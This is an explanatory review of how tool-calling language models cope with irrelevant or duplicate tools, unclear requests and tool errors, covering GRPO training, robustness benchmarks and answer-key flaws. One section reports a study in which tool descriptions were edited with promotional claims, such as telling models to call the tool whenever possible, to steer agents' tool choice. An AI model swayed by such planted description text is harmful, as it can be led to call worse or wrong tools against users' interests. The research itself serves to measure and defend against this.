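# How tool-calling language models handle irrelevant tools, unclear requests and faulty tool outputs, and what reinforcement learning changes

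## Tool calls, policies and reinforcement learning

A tool-calling language model can generate both ordinary text and structured requests for outside software to execute. The software runs the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Tools let the model look up facts newer than its training data and change things in the world, such as a file or a booking. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* traces tool use from early calculator calls to coding agents that chain many calls within a single user request.

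*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks for tool-calling models assume well-formed requests, unambiguous tool lists and tools that work. Deployed systems encounter typos, tools that share a name, and services that stop responding. How a model handles these faults depends partly on its training. Several research groups now prepare models for them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the scores.

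### One complete interaction

Take a request for a share price, an example from Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Before the user types anything, the developer's software has already put a list of tools into the model's input. Each entry has a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments that the tool takes. The entry for a share-price tool could look like this:

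```json
{
  "name": "get_stock_price",
  "description": "Get the latest price of a listed share.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"ticker": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["ticker"]
  }
}
```

The user then asks what Tesla shares cost. From this input, the model generates a tool call one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The call consists of the name `get_stock_price` and the argument `{"ticker": "TSLA"}`. The user gave the company's name but the schema requires a ticker symbol, so the model has to rely on its training to match Tesla to TSLA.

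Generation stops there. A program that Lambert calls the orchestrator parses the call, runs the function and appends the output to the conversation, say `{"ticker": "TSLA", "price": 250.00}` (an invented figure). The model resumes with this longer input and gives the final answer that Tesla trades at $250. A harder request would repeat the loop, which ends when the model produces text with no tool call.

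A model that gets stock prices through a tool has no direct access to the exchange, so it can judge the tool's condition only from the text it receives. If the output doesn't include a date, a price from last Tuesday looks the same as a live one.

### The loop as a decision process

Researchers describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a formalism that *FAMA* (2026) credits to Åström in 1965. In this process, an agent acts in a world whose state it cannot inspect directly. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, which may change the world.

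In Zhou and colleagues' version, the hidden state contains the user's real intent, the inner workings of every tool and the current status of every service. The observation contains only the conversation, the tool list and the tool outputs so far. An action is a tool name with its arguments. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also counts messages to the user as actions, because asking a question is sometimes the right next step.

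The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a_t$, given the history $h_t$ of everything observed and done up to step $t$. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, from request to final answer, and its score is the reward.

A fault can enter at three places: the tool list, the request and the tool output. Zhou and colleagues tie each kind of fault in their benchmark to a bug report or a published study, and they have a real case for every one of these places:

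- **Tool list.** Two servers registered tools under the same name, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents froze.
- **Request.** A user's typo turned "occera_information" into "occrra_information". The model copied the typo into the name of a tool that did not exist, and the call crashed the software that dispatches calls in LlamaIndex, an agent framework.
- **Tool output.** LangChain, another framework, set no time limit by default, so an agent could wait forever for a slow tool.

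Their own scheme has four categories, mainly because it separates extra tools from misleading tool descriptions, both of which appear in the tool list.

Faults such as the typo and the missing time limit are accidental. Deliberate attacks, in which an adversary looks for the most damaging input, have their own benchmarks, such as *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024).

### Learning from records and learning from attempts

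Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples. For tool use, each example is a whole interaction, and training raises the probability of every recorded token given the tokens before it, except for tokens in tool outputs. Developers leave those out of the training loss, Lambert explains, because the model must not learn to predict the external system.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training record stays the same whatever the model would have done. If the model tends to write "Tesla" where the schema requires a ticker, SFT pushes it towards "TSLA" but doesn't train it on what follows the mistake, because the record continues with the output of the correct call. Xu and colleagues make this point about synthetic tool-use data in general, arguing that a fixed request, a predefined call and a static output can supervise a model but don't give it an environment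 to act in.

In reinforcement learning, the current model attempts tasks, a verifier scores these attempts (called rollouts), and an update makes the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable. When the score comes from an automatic check rather than a person's rating, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the call and the answer match a stored reference, and 0 otherwise.

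The environment also has to respond to wrong calls. In Xu and colleagues' mock environment, the correct call returns the stored output and a wrong call returns a generic error message. The rollout continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches the turn limit, so a model that wrote "Tesla" would get the error and could try again.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, puts both kinds of training into one formula for the direction in which the weights move:

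$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} GC(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $q$ is the task, $o$ is a sequence of tokens, and the coefficient $GC$ sets how strongly the update raises each token's probability or, if negative, lowers it. In SFT the sequences come from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates the sequences and the coefficient depends on the reward.

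The source of the training sequences matters by itself. *DeepSeekMath* fine-tuned a small model on correct answers only, sampled either from the starting model or from the current model as training changed it. The two methods did about equally well early on, but sampling from the current model did clearly better later. The experiment used mathematics without faulty tools, so it supports the general case for learning from fresh attempts but provides no direct evidence about robustness.

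### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning method that Xu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use, and *DeepSeekMath* introduced it. The problem it addresses is that a raw reward means little without a baseline. A success on a task that the model always solves carries no information, while a success on a task that it nearly always fails carries a lot. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network, runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

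$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* used rewards from a trained reward model. Later work, such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), uses the same formula with a verifier's reward of 0 or 1.

Suppose the model attempts the share-price task four times and gets the ticker right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 and three times −0.25. The average of their squares is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The successful rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets +1.5 and −0.5 instead.)

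Every token the model generates in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so credit assignment is crude. If a failed rollout contained a correct call followed by a wrong final answer, the update lowers the probability of the correct call too.

To keep each update small, GRPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move that probability very far in the direction the token's advantage favours. The original version also penalises drift away from a reference model, but some later systems omit this penalty, including *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using model for mathematics. The original formula averages the loss within each rollout first, while most current software libraries, according to *PrAg-PO* (2026), average it over all tokens in the group. Averaging over all tokens gives longer rollouts more weight, which matters when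 one attempt makes two tool calls and another makes twenty.

Now let all four attempts fail. The mean is 0 and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so the bare formula gives 0/0, and implementations such as *AgentMath* add a small constant to the denominator so that the advantage comes out as 0. Four successes lead to the same result. Either way the developer has paid for four rollouts and the rewards have taught the model nothing. (A drift penalty can still move the weights, but only back towards the reference model.)

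A task is therefore useful to GRPO only while the current model solves it on some attempts and fails on others. This gives developers a reason besides realism to perturb tasks. Once the model answers the plain share-price question correctly every time, adding a confusing tool may make it fail on some attempts. If the perturbation makes every attempt fail, the advantage is zero again.

Between these extremes, the formula gives extra weight to lopsided groups. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, a success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. These are +1 and −1 when half the rollouts succeed, but a lone success in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, gets about +7.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this as a bias of the method. It also makes a verifier's mistakes more harmful,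 because a rollout wrongly accepted on a very hard task is reinforced most strongly.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled several answers per problem before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the majority answer was right more often, but the share of problems with at least one right answer did not rise. The paper tentatively concludes that training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. For tool use, this suggests but doesn't prove that GRPO alone will not get a model that never reports failed tools to start doing so.

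### The robustness gap

The usual measure of fragility is the robustness gap, which is accuracy on unperturbed tasks minus accuracy on perturbed versions of the same tasks. During training, Chen and colleagues consider the model adapted when the gap falls below five percentage points, and they then increase the noise.

On its own the gap can mislead badly, because it cannot exceed the accuracy on unperturbed tasks. These invented figures show how:

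| | Unperturbed | Perturbed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Weak model | 7% | 4% | 3 points |

The weak model fails almost everything, but its gap is much smaller, so it would count as adapted under a literal reading of the five-point rule. Scores this low do occur. Before any training by Chen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B solved 0.75% of their noisy travel tasks.

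Training can also widen the gap while improving the model. If accuracy rises from 50% to 70% on unperturbed tasks and from 40% to 55% on perturbed ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 15, even though users are better off in both conditions. Zhou and colleagues sometimes report the share of its unperturbed accuracy that a model retains on perturbed tasks. This measure ranks the two models in the table correctly (83% against 57%), but a model that scores 2% in both conditions would retain 100%, so readers need both accuracies.

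### Three benchmarks

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model produces valid serial and parallel calls to functions that experts curated or users contributed. It also tests whether the model abstains when it should make no call, and how it performs on multi-step tasks in which the environment keeps its state between calls.

*ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 entries in Chinese and English, divided into three categories. Normal entries are requests with a known correct call, Agent entries are longer tasks in a simulated setting, and Special entries are requests that the model cannot fulfil as written with the listed tools. A Special request lacks a required value, contains a value in the wrong format or asks for something that no listed tool does, and the model passes if it identifies the problem.

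*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests a model in conversation with a simulated customer on 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode, so the model must guide the customer through part of the repair. Programmed checks on the final state of each telecom task determine success.

Scores on these benchmarks should be interpreted with some care. Many published results use BFCL's third version, which *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) describes as having three parts: Live for queries from real users, Non-Live for synthetic or curated cases, and Multi-turn. The fourth version also measures hallucination and covers agentic tasks, according to *CurateEvo* (2026).

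Every case in ACEBench's Special category involves either a defect in the request or a mismatch between the request and the tool list. Xu and colleagues describe the category as covering noisy, multi-format and erroneous tool outputs, but the benchmark's own definitions include none of these. A higher Special score is therefore evidence about how well a model abstains or asks for clarification, and hardly any evidence about how it handles broken tools.

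Models have become good at the unperturbed tasks. In 2025 Barres and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49% on the telecom tasks. In 2026 figures quoted by Lambert, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 55.7 on the telecom benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, 82.7 after reinforcement learning, and 92.9 after a further step that merged several specialist models into one. These scores give little evidence of how models handle broken tools because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, such benchmarks mostly keep tool execution deterministic.

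## Irrelevant, duplicate and misleadingly described tools

Tool lists in deployed systems are much messier than the one in the share-price example. Many come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets one application connect to tools from many independent servers, whose developers don't coordinate tool names or descriptions. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) analyses the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools. Among the tools that send email, 169 are named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters between them.

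### How a model picks a tool

The application first collects the tools from every connected server and joins each server's name and tool's name into a single name field. If there are too many tools, a separate search step may keep only those that best match the request. The model then receives the remaining entries and makes its choice. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats this choice as a function of the request and the metadata, which in simplified notation is

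$$f(q, m_1, \dots, m_n) \in \{t_1, \dots, t_n, \bot\}$$

Here $q$ is the request, $m_i$ is the metadata of tool $t_i$, and $\bot$ means the model calls no tool. The tool's code is not an input, so the model has to infer what the tool does from its name, description and parameter schema.

An unrelated tool should do the least harm, because neither its name nor its description matches the request. A tool that is nearly equivalent to the right one is harder to reject. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) describes a recurring mistake in which the model picks a tool with a plausible name but the wrong function. Ordinary distractor tests show only that the model failed, so the paper adds six types of probe tool, each designed to expose one weakness.

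If two tools share a name, only the arguments of a call show which one the model selected. A tool described as slow or expensive can also have a name that suggests it is fast or cheap.

### Which cues carry the most weight

Li and colleagues measured the cues separately on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offered each model two, three or five tools that could all serve the request and that differed in one field only, and they rotated the order of the list. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard model of choice among alternatives:

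$$\Pr(Y=i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, $\beta$ is the effect of that version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of being at position $i$ in the list. With position held equal, the odds that the model chooses a tool with the favoured version over one without it are $e^{\beta}$ to 1.

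The parameter schema had the largest effect on which tool the models chose. Among the statistically clear effects in the three-tool tests, the median size was 3.82 for schemas (odds of about 46 to 1) and 1.48 for server names (about 4 to 1). Tool names rarely had a clear effect. Models preferred separate fields to a single bundled object, and they were very sensitive to what a field's name implied. When the researchers renamed an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of two-tool trials. With `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35% to 51%. The name `recipient_id` probably put the models off because it suggests an account number, and the user had supplied an email address. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field.

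In the remaining cases, a tool's position in the list often determined the models' choice. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, each of the five models picked the one listed first in at least 92% of trials.

Every tool in these comparisons could do the job, so a biased choice did the user no harm. In a further test, the choice did matter, because the user asked to copy in a second recipient and only one of two email tools had a field for this. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. But when it also had the `recipient_id` field that models tend to avoid, three of the five chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the rest, these fairly recent models mostly passed over the only tool that could do what the user asked.

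Tool descriptions can shift choices just as strongly. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took single-tool tasks from BFCL, added a second tool with an identical interface and edited only the second tool's description. They ran every pair in both orders because order alone had a large effect. With two identical tools, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of tasks and the second in 13.6%. The table shows each model's ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

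| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the tool is the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claims active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Names Google as the developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Gives a usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 for both models. Overall accuracy barely changed because the tools were identical. GPT-4.1 solved 78.9% of tasks with the most effective single sentence in one tool's description and 81.0% when the descriptions matched. But the same sentence could also lead a model to call a worse tool or the wrong one. *BiasBusters* (2025) also found that models from several developers tend to favour the same tools when several are equivalent, so switching models may not remove the bias.

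### AgentRobustBench

*ToolSandbox* (2024) ran its tasks with the necessary tools plus 0, 3, 10 or all of the remaining tools as distractors, adding those most similar to the necessary tools first. In separate tests, each with three distractors, it replaced tool names with less informative ones or deleted parts of the documentation.

AgentRobustBench extends this approach to a wider set of faults. Zhou and colleagues took 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks, each with a known correct call, and perturbed them in 22 ways to produce 3,522 harder versions. The original tasks offer few tools, averaging 2.8 to 7.8 per task depending on the benchmark. Fixed rules score every answer, without a judge model.

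The 22 types form four groups. The wording group contains typos, reworded requests and reworded descriptions of tools and parameters. A weaker model wrote the typos because stronger ones tended to correct them silently or refuse. In the extra-tool group, five types add a second tool with the same name as the correct one. They differ in whether the added tool has a description and parameters, and whether these are right. The sixth type adds tools that do nearly the same thing as the correct one. In one task about identifying a gene mutation, the list grew from two tools to six, and the added tools included `mutation_type.annotate` and `mutation_type.predict_effect`.

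In the runtime group, the model's first call returns an error such as a timeout, and the model has one more turn to recover. The metadata group changes tool names and adds advertised costs or response times to descriptions. Some types also add a preference, such as low cost, to the request. Zhou and colleagues call the metadata changes "reward perturbations" because, in the paper's decision-process framework, the value of choosing a tool can depend on its cost or speed. The changes do not affect the reward that a model receives in training.

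Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models. Most are open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, two are their own models trained on perturbed tasks, and the only closed one is OpenAI's o4-mini. Averaging the reported gaps over all 21 gives these losses:

| Group | Label in the paper | Types | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Observation | 4 | 2.7 points |
| Extra tools | Action | 6 | 15.0 points |
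| Runtime errors | Transition | 6 | 29.3 points |
| Tool metadata | Reward | 6 | 40.8 points |

Every model lost less than 5 points in the wording group, and nearly all lost between 10 and 20 when the list contained extra tools. Each model's figure has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points, so the large differences between groups are reliable, though small differences between models often aren't.

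The group averages combine effects of different sizes. Typos lowered scores by about 8 points on average, while rewording the tool descriptions barely changed them. The small effect of rewording is compatible with the findings of Faghih and colleagues because Zhou and colleagues preserved the descriptions' meaning, whereas the strongest edits by Faghih and colleagues added a sales pitch to the description of one of two otherwise identical tools.

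Adding near-equivalent tools lowers accuracy by 8.5 points on average, and adding same-name copies lowers it considerably more for most models. The same-name figures are less exact because 51 of the 199 tasks, all from a benchmark called ToolEyes, are included in unperturbed accuracy but not in the results for the same-name or metadata perturbations. If those tasks are easier or harder than the others, the measured drop is distorted.

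### Is the tool marked wrong always wrong?

The metadata result is the most striking in the benchmark, and it needs the most checking. In a typical metadata task, the user asks for a cheap or fast option and the list offers two similar tools. The distractor has a suffix such as `_Budget` or `_Fast`, but its description lists a higher cost or a longer wait. Zhou and colleagues report that the most common failure is name bias, in which the model follows the suffix and disregards the description. This is a real mistake, because the description contains the information the user asked the model to act on.

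Other types in the group make it possible to test this explanation. Two of them replace the advertising suffix with a neutral one such as `_1`, and two give the tool that counts as correct an abbreviated name. The average losses over the 21 models, calculated from the paper's detailed results, are:

| Naming pattern | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Neutral suffix on the distractor | 26 points |
| Advertising suffix on the distractor | 36 points |
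| Abbreviated name on the reference tool | 55 points |

The advertising suffix therefore adds about 10 points, which is evidence of name bias. The comparison is not entirely reliable, because the paper's two printed examples of the advertising pattern show the neutral suffix `_1`. The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that tool names rarely matter, but their tests used ordinary alternative names for the same tool, and no request expressed a preference that a name could appear to satisfy.

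The abbreviated types have a more serious problem. In one of the paper's case studies, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The original list includes `country_info.capital`, and calling it with "Brazil" is the correct answer. The perturbation adds `cou_info.cap` and makes it the only correct tool, but leaves `country_info.capital` in the list. The model calls `country_info.capital` as before and scores zero.

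Zhou and colleagues attribute this choice to name bias too, reasoning that only the description identifies the abbreviated tool. But the request, as printed, contains no preference about price or speed, and the call that the benchmark marks as wrong would have given the user the capital.

The scores on these two types seem to result from such a rule. On one of them, every model scores between 4% and 14%, including o4-mini at 10%. A model that picked at random between the old tool and the new one would do much better, so the models must prefer the full name very consistently. This bias harms the user only if the tool with the abbreviated name is better for the request. These two types are also among the four for which Zhou and colleagues found no bug report that exactly matches the perturbation.

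Without the abbreviated types, the average loss from misleading metadata falls from 41 points to 31, close to the 29 points for runtime errors. For o4-mini, it falls from 33 points to 13. Misleading metadata still causes substantial losses, but it ranks as the worst of the four groups largely because of tasks with a doubtful answer key.

A third case study, also involving a reworded description, raises a similar doubt. The user asks the model to book a meeting with all employees of a company who aren't travelling, using one call, but the only real tool returns a list of the company's members. The reference answer is to fetch that list. After Zhou and colleagues reworded the tool's description, the model decided that no call was appropriate, which counted as a failure. Fetching the list could be a useful first step, but it wouldn't book the meeting or show who is travelling, so declining seems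 at least as reasonable.

### Model size

Larger models are not reliably more robust in this benchmark. LoopTool is a family of models trained for tool use with reinforcement learning, and its two sizes show the pattern:

| | LoopTool-8B | LoopTool-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed accuracy | 71.4% | 77.9% |
| Loss from extra tools | 17.3 points | 12.0 points |
| Loss from metadata | 42.9 points | 50.9 points |
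| Loss from runtime errors | 29.6 points | 39.6 points |

The metadata gap grew by 8 points, but 6.5 of these came from the larger model's higher accuracy on unperturbed tasks. Its accuracy on perturbed tasks was only about 1.5 points lower than the smaller model's, well within the margin of error. These results therefore show that the extra size didn't help with perturbed metadata, but not that it did harm.

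MUA-RL-32B, from another family trained with reinforcement learning, is an exception: it did slightly better with extra tools than without them, with a measured gap of −1.0 points. When the list contained a same-name copy with the correct description but no parameters, the model scored 74.0%, against 68.3% on unperturbed tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the distractors helped it tell the tools apart. The missing ToolEyes tasks could also explain the difference, or it may be noise, since the margin of error is 7 points.

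Larger Qwen3 models scored higher on one kind of metadata task, in which the distractor's name advertised speed. Qwen3-8B scored 25.5%, Qwen3-14B 28.4% and Qwen3-32B 59.8%. Size may have helped here, but LoopTool-32B and MUA-RL-32B, which are based on Qwen3 and further trained for tool use, scored only 31.4% and 33.3% on the same tasks.

### Longer tool lists

AgentRobustBench adds at most a few tools to a short list, while a real application may offer hundreds. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools and ran 500 requests at each length. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time with 10 tools, and its accuracy was about 10 points lower with 100. The other two models declined by similar amounts. AgentRobustBench's models lost almost as much, 8.5 points, when the benchmark added only a few near-equivalent tools. This suggests that the similarity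 of the added tools matters as well as their number, although the two experiments used different models and tasks, so the match may be a coincidence. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found losses from both longer lists and more similar tools.

A long enough list of tools doesn't fit into the model's input. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent based on a Qwen model with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. Using the ordinary method of putting every tool's schema into the input, the agent solved 9 of 10 tasks with both 42 and 200 tools, although the schemas for 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens per turn. With 2,000 tools, the input exceeded the model's limit and the agent solved none of the tasks.

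Ten tasks are too few to detect a modest decline, and *HumanMCP* used small models built for efficiency. Neither paper therefore shows how well the strongest current models choose from a long list of tools that does fit.

The usual remedy is to search the catalogue first and show the model only the best matches, but the search can miss the right tool. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, the search returned 65% of the needed tools when the catalogue held 200 tools and 44% when it held 2,000. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy on scientific problems. It attributes this to near-identical tools, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, crowding the right one out of the search results. Even when the search returns the right tool, the model still has to distinguish it from similar ones.

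A missed tool does less harm if the system can recover. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, the system tried other ways of finding a tool when the search failed. With a catalogue of 2,000 tools and no limit on this process, the agent solved 4 of 10 tasks and used about 370,000 tokens per task. When it instead retried once over the full catalogue by writing code to call the tools, with at most two further requests after that, it solved 9 of 10 and used about 34,000 tokens per task.

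## Indirect, ambiguous and unanswerable requests

A model with one well-described tool can still fail because of what the user writes. Some unclear requests need a clarifying question, but many don't, and a model that always asks soon becomes as annoying as one that always guesses. The right response depends on what is unclear.

### Five kinds of request

Suppose that `get_stock_price` is the only tool in the list and that the plain request is "What do Tesla shares cost?" The variations below need different responses:

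| Kind of request | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "How much is one share of Tesla at the moment?" | Make the same call, with `TSLA` |
| Indirect reference | "What are shares in the maker of the Model Y trading at?" | Infer that the company is Tesla, then call with `TSLA` |
| Missing required value | "What's the share price today?" | Ask which company |
| No tool serves or needs it | "Sell my Tesla shares", or "What does 'share price' mean?" | Decline the first, answer the second without a tool |
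| Change midway | "What do Tesla shares cost?", then "Sorry, I meant Ford" | Drop Tesla and call with `F` |

The type of a request depends on the conversation and the available tools as well as its wording. "What's the share price today?" is missing the company if it opens the conversation, but after a long exchange about Tesla it is an indirect reference, and the model should just make the call. The request to sell shares becomes an ordinary one once the developer adds a trading tool. When a user changes their mind, looking up a price will have done almost no harm, but selling the wrong shares will have done a great deal.

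Some requests are ambiguous but don't always need a clarifying question. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two listed classes of shares, with the tickers GOOGL and GOOG, so a request for "Alphabet's share price" doesn't specify which class the user means. The two prices are usually close, and most users would rather get either one than be asked to choose. But a user who wants to buy Alphabet shares would probably want to be asked.

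### Rewordings and strict answer keys

Reworded requests should be easy to handle, because they keep the original meaning and leave nothing out. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested this on 200 single-turn tasks from BFCL. They had Llama 3.1 70B reword each request while keeping its meaning and parameter values. One of the two researchers read 50 of the rewordings and found no change of meaning. The researchers then gave nine models the original and reworded requests with the same tools, and scored the calls by BFCL's method, which parses each call and checks its arguments against stored lists of accepted values.

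| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 82.5% | 14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5% | 78.5% | 16.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 points |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5% | 77.0% | 17.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.5% | 76.5% | 16.0 points |
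| o1-mini | 90.5% | 77.0% | 13.5 points |

The paper reports these losses as a share of each model's original accuracy. The five open models, listed first in the table, lost 13% to 19%, and the three closed models lost 8% to 17%. The table omits the ninth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its printed scores don't match its printed percentages. They are identical to GPT-4o mini's, so the mismatch is probably a copying error.

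The losses may overstate how sensitive these models are to phrasing, because BFCL can mark a correct call as wrong. One original request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the rewritten version said "Miami,FL". The models set the location to "Miami, FL". BFCL's list of accepted values for that argument includes "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and even the state alone, "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so the call scored zero.

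Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor traced 70% to 90% of the errors to mismatched argument values like this one, and they blame most of the loss on the scoring. That could explain the result for Llama 3.1 70B, which failed 17.5% of the reworded tasks. If 70% to 90% of those failures were good values missing from the list, its real accuracy was about 95% to 98%, close to its 96.5% on the original wording. But this is the best case for the model, because a mismatched value can also be wrong, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

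How researchers reword a request also matters. In AgentRobustBench, wording changes, including typos, lowered scores by only 2.7 points on average. Zhou and colleagues instructed the paraphrasing model to keep every location, name, number and date unchanged, and the model that added typos to keep numbers, dates and proper nouns unchanged, so the strings in the answer key survived. Many of Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's rewrites changed the form of a name, which is probably why they found much larger losses.

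In a second test, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original wording and added about three related tools per task. The losses were smaller, at 1% to 8%, but they consider these to be real mistakes by the models. One of their examples is still debatable. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, a model fetched the complete league table instead of just that club's ranking. That call is clumsier than the reference call, but its output contains the ranking, and the model could have found it there if given another turn.

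Such an answer key may be good enough for ranking models. It does more harm in reinforcement learning, because GRPO would make the acceptable answer "Miami, FL" less probable. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system that generates tasks for training tool-calling models, addresses part of the problem by masking the arguments whose values don't affect whether a call is correct. Masking wouldn't help with "Miami, FL", because the location does affect correctness. For such cases, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing the meaning of the two values instead of their spelling.

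### When a question is worth asking

The difference between an indirect reference and a missing value is a matter of degree. A model can be practically certain which ticker "the maker of the Model Y" refers to. "That electric car company" probably means Tesla, but it could mean another company. A model could always ask, and it should when the expected harm from guessing wrong outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

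Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong call and $c$ the cost of a question, which covers the user's time and irritation. Guessing costs $(1-p)L$ on average. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking costs $c$ and nothing more. The model should therefore ask if

$$(1-p)L > c.$$

If $p = 0.8$, $L = 10$ and $c = 1$, guessing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and asking has a loss of 1, so the model should ask even though its guess would be right four times out of five. In general, it should ask whenever $p$ is below $1 - c/L$, which is 0.9 here.

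That threshold depends heavily on the stakes. A wrong price lookup is easy to correct, so $L$ might be only 2, and the model should guess if it is more than 50% sure. If the model is about to sell shares, $L$ might be 100, and it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. Whether to guess or ask about the same vague phrase can therefore depend on the tool.

Three things complicate the rule. First, users sometimes don't reply or don't know the answer. If a question settles the matter with probability $q$ and the model otherwise falls back on its guess, asking is worthwhile only if $q(1-p)L > c$. With the numbers above, a question that works 40% of the time reduces the expected loss by 0.8, which is less than $c = 1$, so the model should guess.

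Second, the model has to estimate $p$, and it may be overconfident. If it estimates a 95% chance of guessing correctly when the true chance is 80%, it will guess, because the expected penalty appears to be 0.5, compared with 1 for asking a question. The average penalty for guessing is actually 2.

The model often has more than two options. If the list includes a tool that searches for companies by name, the model can look up the missing value without asking the user. It can also guess and say what it assumed ("Tesla, Inc. is trading at $250"), which makes a mistake less harmful because the user can spot it.

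Benchmark and reward designers often set these penalties unintentionally. In a single-turn test where the correct response is a tool call, a question scores zero and a guess scores $p$ on average, so guessing is the better policy even at $p = 0.1$. In a longer simulated conversation with no penalty for questions, $c$ is 0, and a model loses nothing by asking whenever it has the slightest doubt. Heavy training on either could teach a model to guess or ask more often than real users would like.

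### Hiding details on purpose

To train a model to ask for missing information, developers need incomplete requests and a user who can supply what is missing. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SynthAgent that produces both. A strong language model first invents a task, a workflow for solving it and a set of tools. The full request would spell out the workflow, such as checking the logs, verifying the state of the database and rolling back the latest release.

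The language model then rewrites this as a minimal request, in which the user says only that the checkout service is returning errors again and asks the agent to fix it. It moves key details, such as that version 2.1 has just gone live, into a private context that only a simulated user can see. Another language model plays this user and reveals a detail when the agent asks. The dataset has 15,096 such tasks, with about four tools each.

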